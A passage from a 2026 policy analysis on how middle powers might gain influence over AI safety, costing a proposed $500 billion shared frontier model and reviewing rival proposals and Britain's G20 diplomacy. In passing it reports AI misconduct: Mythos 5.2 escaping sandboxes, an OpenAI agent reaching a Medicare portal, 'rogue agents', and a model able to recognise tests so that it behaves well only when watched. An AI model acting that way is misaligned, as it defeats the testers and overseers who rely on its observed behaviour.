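In mid-September, roughly a week before Albanese spoke, OpenAI promised regular reports on misbehaving models (Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* (2026)). His complaint therefore cannot explain the promise, although earlier private contacts might have contributed. The company later admitted to an Australian inquiry that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Despite this apology, no change in OpenAI's practices has yet been traced to Australia.

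### When public pressure works, and when it doesn't

The victims in January and February were easy to see. A minister didn't need to understand how an image model works to know that Grok should not produce undressed images of schoolgirls, and xAI could hardly argue that the danger was speculative. By contrast, Britain's AI Security Institute had no victims to cite when it reported Mythos 5.2's sandbox escapes. Its findings are not known to have led to any change in the model.

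The fixes also required little from either company. When Reuters gave the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, all three refused, so xAI was being asked to do what its rivals already did. OpenAI gives up almost nothing by providing a contact point for the Canadian police. It has resisted when it had more to lose, as with the chat records, which could be used against it in court. A government that asked a developer to delay a new model by three months, or to give up a profitable ability, should expect at least as much resistance.

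Even for a large and determined country, blocking also works best when the people causing the harm use the product inside that country. Indonesia could make it harder for Indonesians to make fake nude images of their classmates with Grok, at least those who didn't know how to get round the block. But blocking a model would not protect Indonesia from a pathogen that somebody made with it in another country. Nor would a ban on ChatGPT have kept OpenAI's agent out of the Medicare portal, because the company was running the agent itself.

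Pressure after one scandal can lead to rules that apply before the next. In September, Ofcom told technology companies in general that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate deepfakes. Learning from the first cases is a cruel but workable way to regulate harms like this, which are terrible for the victims but don't threaten a whole society. It is much worse for an AI-assisted pandemic. A government could probably get any change it asked for afterwards, but the first case might kill millions of people.

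## A shared frontier model: the proposals and their cost

None of the national models described so far comes near the frontier, so they don't show whether a frontier model would bring more influence. No middle power could pay for such a model alone. Several writers have therefore proposed that allied democracies build one together.

### Leicht's $500 billion project

Days after the US government cut off Fable in June 2026, Leicht estimated in *The Moonshot* that a coalition would need roughly $500 billion over four years to build a shared frontier model. He argues that the best models will give their owners a decisive economic and military lead, and that the American government has become too erratic for its allies to rely on. If both are true, he argues, a country that doesn't own a frontier model is at the mercy of those that do.

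He expects the European Union, Canada and Australia to form the core. Britain, Japan and South Korea would be welcome, but he doubts they would reliably join, because they depend too heavily on American security guarantees. Other countries could pay for access without getting a full vote. A small group of founders would run the project like a private company, and each member would appoint a senior official, a "project czar", to deal with the project. It would absorb teams from companies such as Mistral and Cohere but not keep their corporate structures, since neither has come close to the frontier.

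| Item | Cost | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300bn | About 3 million Blackwell-class chips, drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts |
| Political support at home | $80bn | Energy subsidies, payments to host regions and to people who lose out |
| Staff | $65bn | 7 founders, about 150 senior researchers and 3,000 others |
| Existing companies | $25bn | Roughly half of the middle powers' AI sector |
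| Temporary computing | $25bn | Rented chips and converted public supercomputers |
| Power | $13bn | Electricity, grid improvements and new generation |
| Foreign coding agents | $3bn | American AI systems to write code for the first 18 months |

The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht warns that his figures may be far off and vouches only for the order of magnitude. Some details are inconsistent. For example, he budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers over four years, but at the $5 million to $8 million a year he suggests for each, they would cost $3 billion to $5 billion.

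His power estimate also looks low. Mistral's French cluster and Just Security's estimate for Abu Dhabi both imply between 2.6 and 2.9 kilowatts per chip, so 3 million chips would need about eight gigawatts, or 70 terawatt-hours a year at full load. Even at $60 a megawatt-hour, which is cheap for European industry, the $3 billion he sets aside for electricity would last less than nine months. But these errors are small next to the price of the chips, and his figure for the largest item is closer to other estimates. It works out at $46 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI's Stargate was announced at $500 billion for ten gigawatts, or $50 billion per gigawatt, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a range of $50 billion to $60 billion in 2025.

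### Half a per cent of output

Spread evenly, the project would cost $125 billion a year. The EU, Canada and Australia together produced about $25 trillion of goods and services in 2025, so they would spend 0.5 per cent of their output. If Britain, Japan and South Korea joined, combined output would rise to about $35 trillion and the share would fall to 0.36 per cent.

Rich countries can afford that. In 2025 Germany alone created a €500 billion infrastructure fund, though it will spend the money over twelve years. But $125 billion is roughly half of the EU's annual budget, and the project would spend the equivalent of Mistral's €1.7 billion funding round in about six days.

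Spending on this scale would make the coalition comparable to a single American company. Brookings expects Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, an average of more than $140 billion each, and concludes that no coalition of middle powers could approach those levels. That is true of the five companies' combined spending, but the coalition would need to match only one leading developer and would at first have far fewer customers to serve.

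Governments would find it harder to agree to fund a shared model than to afford one. Leicht told Reed in an interview that probably no treasury in the world would happily buy its share of a speculative venture with no clear customers.

### A target that moves

Reports that a Chinese company trained a leading model for a few million dollars count only the cost of the final training run. A developer also pays for failed experiments, trial models and the AI agents that write much of its code. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including roughly $5 billion on research and training. The final training runs of the models it released accounted for only a small part of that.

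Those final runs are also getting more expensive. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, put the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. Suppose a run costs $500 million when the project starts. If costs keep multiplying by 2 to 3.5 each year, as Woodward and Rogoyski report, a comparable run would cost $2 billion to $6 billion two years later and $8 billion to $75 billion after four. The coalition could afford the lower figures, but $75 billion would take a quarter of its budget for chips and data centres.

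Europe's existing plans are much smaller. The EU intends to build five "gigafactories" with just over 100,000 AI chips each. Together they would have slightly fewer chips than Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which has about 550,000, and a sixth of the number Leicht's project would need. The EU has promised about €20 billion for AI computing, which Chatham House compares to 5 per cent of Stargate's budget. At Leicht's prices, 500,000 chips and their buildings would cost $46 billion to $50 billion, so more than half of the money for the gigafactories would have to come from elsewhere.

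Delay raises the cost. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the coalition would need 40 per cent of its annual budget to match each extra gigawatt an American rival built. Leicht told Reed that the total rises by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. At that rate, his June estimate would have reached $600 billion by December.

In an interview published by 80,000 Hours, Leicht says the project might release a frontier model within two years of its launch, and that a big data centre realistically takes 18 to 24 months to build. The coalition would therefore have to do most of its early research on rented chips. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent xAI's Colossus cluster, and at that price Leicht's $25 billion for temporary computing would last 20 months. The schedule is just about possible if nothing goes wrong, but public projects with 29 member governments rarely run that smoothly.

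### Why Leicht rejects a cheaper version

*The Moonshot* is consistent with Leicht's earlier objections to modest national models and to regulation from outside. According to Schwab and colleagues, he thought the urge for sovereignty would leave middle powers on a "permanent periphery". In all of these arguments, power belongs to whoever builds the best models. He now concedes that sceptics like him dismissed a full-scale attempt too quickly. But he still expects that "in the real world, none of this will happen", and prefers deals for access to American models.

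He most strongly criticizes the compromise governments usually choose, a "fast-follower" that stays a few months behind the frontier. If Washington restricts access to the best models, the follower can't study or imitate them, and a model of last year's quality won't protect anyone from this year's. The country doesn't need a follower if Washington leaves access open, because it can import the best models.

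This is a good argument against expecting influence from Mistral's Large 4 or South Korea's contest. It is less convincing about insurance, because access can fail for a few weeks and then return, as it did in June. *Against Comparative Advantage*, by a former member of the British taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, makes the best case for the compromise. It recommends state-backed national labs that would extend the open-weight frontier, cooperate informally and perhaps merge later. These labs would provide a fallback for sensitive work and some bargaining power.

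According to the essay, the World Bank advised South Korea in 1969 against making steel, and in 1981 described the Korean steelmaker POSCO as the world's most efficient. But a steelmaker that takes twelve years to catch up can still sell its steel, while an AI model that only matched the frontier of twelve years earlier would be worthless.

### Pooling the training

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* proposes a looser arrangement. Member countries would share the cost of training a model, and each would then run its own copy. The essay compares training to writing a book and running the model to printing copies. Writing the book costs the same however many people read it, so it makes sense to share that cost, while each country can print as many copies as it needs.

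This arrangement solves a problem that Leicht's project would face after launch. A member with its own copy could keep using the model if the coalition fell apart, and no other government could withdraw it. But nobody could withdraw it for safety reasons either. Every country with a copy would also have to protect it from theft, so the weights would be only as secure as the least careful member's servers.

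The plan relies partly on federated learning, in which several computing centres train a model together without sending each other their data. France's national computing agency and the University of Bristol are working on the method. It would let governments contribute medical or tax records that they could not legally send abroad. But no one is known to have trained a frontier model this way, and the centres' machines are small for the task. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 chips, less than 1 per cent of the number Leicht thinks necessary.

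The essay's account of the available talent is also optimistic. It says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries outside the United States and China, but that figure includes Europeans and Canadians who already work for American companies, whom the coalition would have to lure home. The essay also argues that clever design can make up for scale and cites Mistral, but Mistral's later Large 4 is still far behind the American models.

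The proposal cites CERN, Airbus and the ITER fusion reactor as precedents for pooling resources. They show that governments can share the cost and ownership of difficult technology for decades, but Airbus and ITER have moved slowly. Airbus took about thirty years to deliver more aircraft in a single year than Boeing. The ITER partners signed their agreement in 2006 and don't expect to start research operations until 2034. A shared frontier model would also have to compete with companies that release better models every few months, and CERN never faced competition like that.

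### What a shared model would do for safety

Owning a frontier developer would give the coalition legal power over at least one frontier model. Its members could write public testing into the founding agreement, give their safety institutes access to the model's inner workings and require a vote before each release. They could have all four grades of influence used here (access, information, change and veto) over the same model. They could also publish how they tested it, which would make it harder for American companies to say such tests are impractical.

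Influence over the American companies would have to come through bargaining. If Europe had a comparable model of its own, it could recall GPT-6 Astra and European hospitals and banks would still have frontier AI. Britain could pass a testing law with less fear of losing access to American models. This is the strongest safety argument for the project, but it applies only if the shared model is at the frontier.

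But a coalition could spend the $500 billion and get none of this. Leicht's budget has no line for safety testing, although four years of an institute like Britain's would cost less than a thousandth of the total. He wants the czars to tell the project when it nears a government's limits, and to tell governments when they are obstructing progress. The members would have spent about $250 billion by the time the first frontier model was ready. If their testers then found that it gave useful help with a pathogen, ministers would have to explain a long delay to voters while American rivals kept selling their models. France's conduct over the AI Act suggests what a government may do when a much smaller investment is at stake.

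The project would also add a competitor to a race that already worries its participants. It would need to hire hundreds of researchers from American labs, partly for the secrets they know, a practice Leicht calls "somewhat legal industrial espionage". The labs might respond by sharing less with outsiders, including safety researchers. If the American government saw a rival catching up, it would have another reason to oppose rules that slowed its own companies. A new developer could still improve safety if it were much more careful than the others, but being careful takes time, and the project would start years behind.

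### Chips, coding agents and defectors

The coalition would depend on the United States for what it needed most at the start, Nvidia's chips and the best coding agents. Anthropic already restricts the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones. Leicht finds it hard to believe that a government frightened by Fable's abilities would let foreigners buy the means to build a similar model.

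His answer is a "coercion shield". If the US government stopped chip sales, the members would withhold lithography machines and raw materials, and memory chips too if South Korea had joined. He thinks this has a better chance than earlier threats like it because the demand is modest and because Nvidia, which would lose a large customer and its own supplies, would lobby for the coalition in Washington. He admits it is a very risky bet. It also has a drawback for safety, because a coalition that had used its best threat to keep buying chips would have little leverage left to demand that OpenAI or Anthropic accept outside testing.

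*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) avoids the problem by putting the United States in charge. Allies would commit in advance to buying the next generation of chips for a joint training cluster, under an arrangement modelled on the Joint Strike Fighter, an American-led programme with contractors in several countries. This would secure the chips but leave Washington in control, so an ally that joined to avoid a repeat of June 2026 would have paid for a model that the same government could withdraw.

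A member might also leave, for example if the United States offered it data centres and an exemption from export controls. Leicht thinks Britain is the most likely to accept such an offer. He therefore proposes that members hand over most of their money, staff and computing at the start, with no right to take them back. That would discourage members from leaving, but it would also make cautious finance ministers less willing to join.

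The blogger guywj, replying in *The Future's Not Set*, suggests that the same countries first test their alliance on something cheaper, by pooling the parts of the supply chain they control and bargaining together for access to American models. If the alliance broke up, they would learn this without losing $500 billion, and if it held, they could still build a model later. The advice is sensible, but if Leicht is right about the cost of delay, a two-year trial would add $400 billion to the bill.

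### Carnegie's four futures

Whether the money would be well spent depends on how AI develops. In October 2026, Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment sorted the possibilities by how fast the frontier advances and by the size of the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and open or otherwise cheap ones.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
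| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

When the gap is small, a shared frontier model is a poor investment at either speed, because a country can download a model that is nearly as good. It gains more by adopting AI quickly, as Leicht and Ball recommend. Distrust of Chinese models could still justify building a trustworthy open-weight alternative, but that would cost far less than $500 billion.

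A shared frontier model makes the most sense if frontier models are much better than cheap ones and progress is slow. Cheap models would then be a poor substitute, so losing access to frontier models would do harm, and a coalition that needed four years to catch up could still reach the frontier.

Middle powers most need a shared model in Chokepoint World, where it is also least likely to succeed. In that world, a few American companies have models that nobody can copy, and national security agencies push to restrict them. The cost of catching up rises every month, and Washington has its strongest reasons to withhold chips. Carnegie suggests that some middle powers would do better to hold a part of the supply chain that the United States can't do without. Leicht assumes this world when he makes the case for the project, which helps explain why he is so doubtful that it would work.

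The evidence from 2026 points towards Chokepoint World, at least in cyber security. Progress was fast, and even Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models. The gap may matter much less for translating documents or running a factory. Carnegie also stresses that the world may move from one scenario to another, which is a problem for a project that must commit most of its money at the start.

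### Factories in exchange for access

In his essay "Alliance Engine", Leicht favors a trade in which American companies supply the models and allied manufacturers supply factories, industrial data and expertise. Governments would encourage joint ventures and loosen rules on industrial data. Each side would come to depend on the other, so neither could easily exploit or abandon its partner.

Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist, calls this capture. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), she argues that the partner with better alternatives takes most of the profit, whatever the terms of the contract. A manufacturer that has built its production around one company's model, running on that company's cloud, no longer has an alternative. In a second essay, *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), she compares the offer to the one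 European businesses accepted from app stores and search engines. Those businesses also expected fair terms because the platforms needed them. She wants Europe to build its own computing infrastructure and thinks open-weight models have made the panic about frontier access unnecessary.

The events of June support her argument about dependence. If a German carmaker's production line had run on Fable, the line could have stopped on a Friday evening, while Anthropic would have lost only one of its many customers. German servers would not have prevented the stoppage. Leicht could answer that Washington would hesitate to cut off factories on which the American economy relied. That might be true after years of integration, but the manufacturers would be exposed to a cutoff from the first day.

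Caffarra is less persuasive when she plays down the importance of frontier models. Open-weight models may be good enough for most factory work, but they were not good enough to replace Mythos in finding software flaws. Her alternative would also take years and, like every other proposal, would need Nvidia's chips for some time.

Neither is mainly about safety. Integration could bring some influence over safety, since carmakers and drug companies have strict safety rules and could demand evidence that a model behaves reliably. But a factory owner cares about faulty parts and leaked designs, and has no particular reason to ask whether the model would help somebody make a virus.

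### Using the leverage to stop superintelligence

Conjecture, a London AI company, and the campaign group ControlAI instead want middle powers to use their combined weight to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Under their plan, these countries would sign a binding agreement not to develop it, without waiting for the United States or China to join. Members would restrict trade with countries that stayed outside, including trade in the goods AI developers need, and would treat an attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their own security. As more countries joined, the disadvantages of staying outside would grow until the superpowers preferred to negotiate.

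This is the only course discussed here that aims directly at a veto. It doesn't need a shared model, and it would rule out a shared model as ambitious as the one Leicht proposes. All the possible members together have a larger economy than the United States, so their trade restrictions would hurt.

This is also the largest demand anyone has proposed making of Washington. South Korea would hesitate to withhold memory chips to secure thirty days of testing, and here it would be asking the American government to give up something it regards as a strategic imperative. Members would face retaliation against their trade and defence, and some would be tempted to make their own deals with Washington. The two organisations can reply that these risks are acceptable if the alternative is losing control of the world to a machine or its owner. The plan therefore depends on convincing governments that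 the danger is near, because they would then be ready to take risks that now look absurd.

Forethought, a research organisation, proposes that middle powers make a narrower demand, which is that a superintelligence would refuse to help the United States or China disempower them. They should keep as much economic and military leverage as they can and use it to ensure this. Meeting the demand would change how developers train their models, so it fits the definition of safety influence. Compliance would be hard to verify, however. Outside testers could ask a model to plan the subjugation of Canada and see whether it refused, but a model as good at recognising tests as Mythos 5.2 might refuse only because the request looked like a test.

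### Britain and the G20

The British government has chosen diplomacy. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help. In July, the think tank had urged the government to seek sovereignty "by coalition" and said the AI Security Institute gives Britain standing "that capital cannot buy" (*What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy*, 2026).

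Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the prime minister presented Britain as an honest broker for a worldwide AI agreement. Two days later, news emerged that the White House had asked American companies to keep new models from Britain's testers.

On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that countries must agree on one principle, that humans always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was speeding up development (transcript in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026), his planned agreement,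 called the Manchester Compact, would seek independent checks on AI safety, reports of incidents and a way for people to step in.

The G20 includes the United States and China, so an agreement there could cover every frontier developer, which no coalition of middle powers could achieve alone. But the G20 works by consensus and its declarations aren't binding. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, supports the effort and says it needs both superpowers. The Greek news site Enikos (2026), summarising Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies among the obstacles. In New Delhi, the host got nearly everyone to sign by leaving out the difficult parts.

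Britain has also weakened its own position. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home. It will therefore ask other countries to endorse independent checks that its own business secretary has refused to make compulsory. Seeking an agreement first makes some sense, because an international rule would avoid the risk that companies punish Britain for acting alone. However, if the talks fail, Britain will have spent another year with neither an agreement nor a law.
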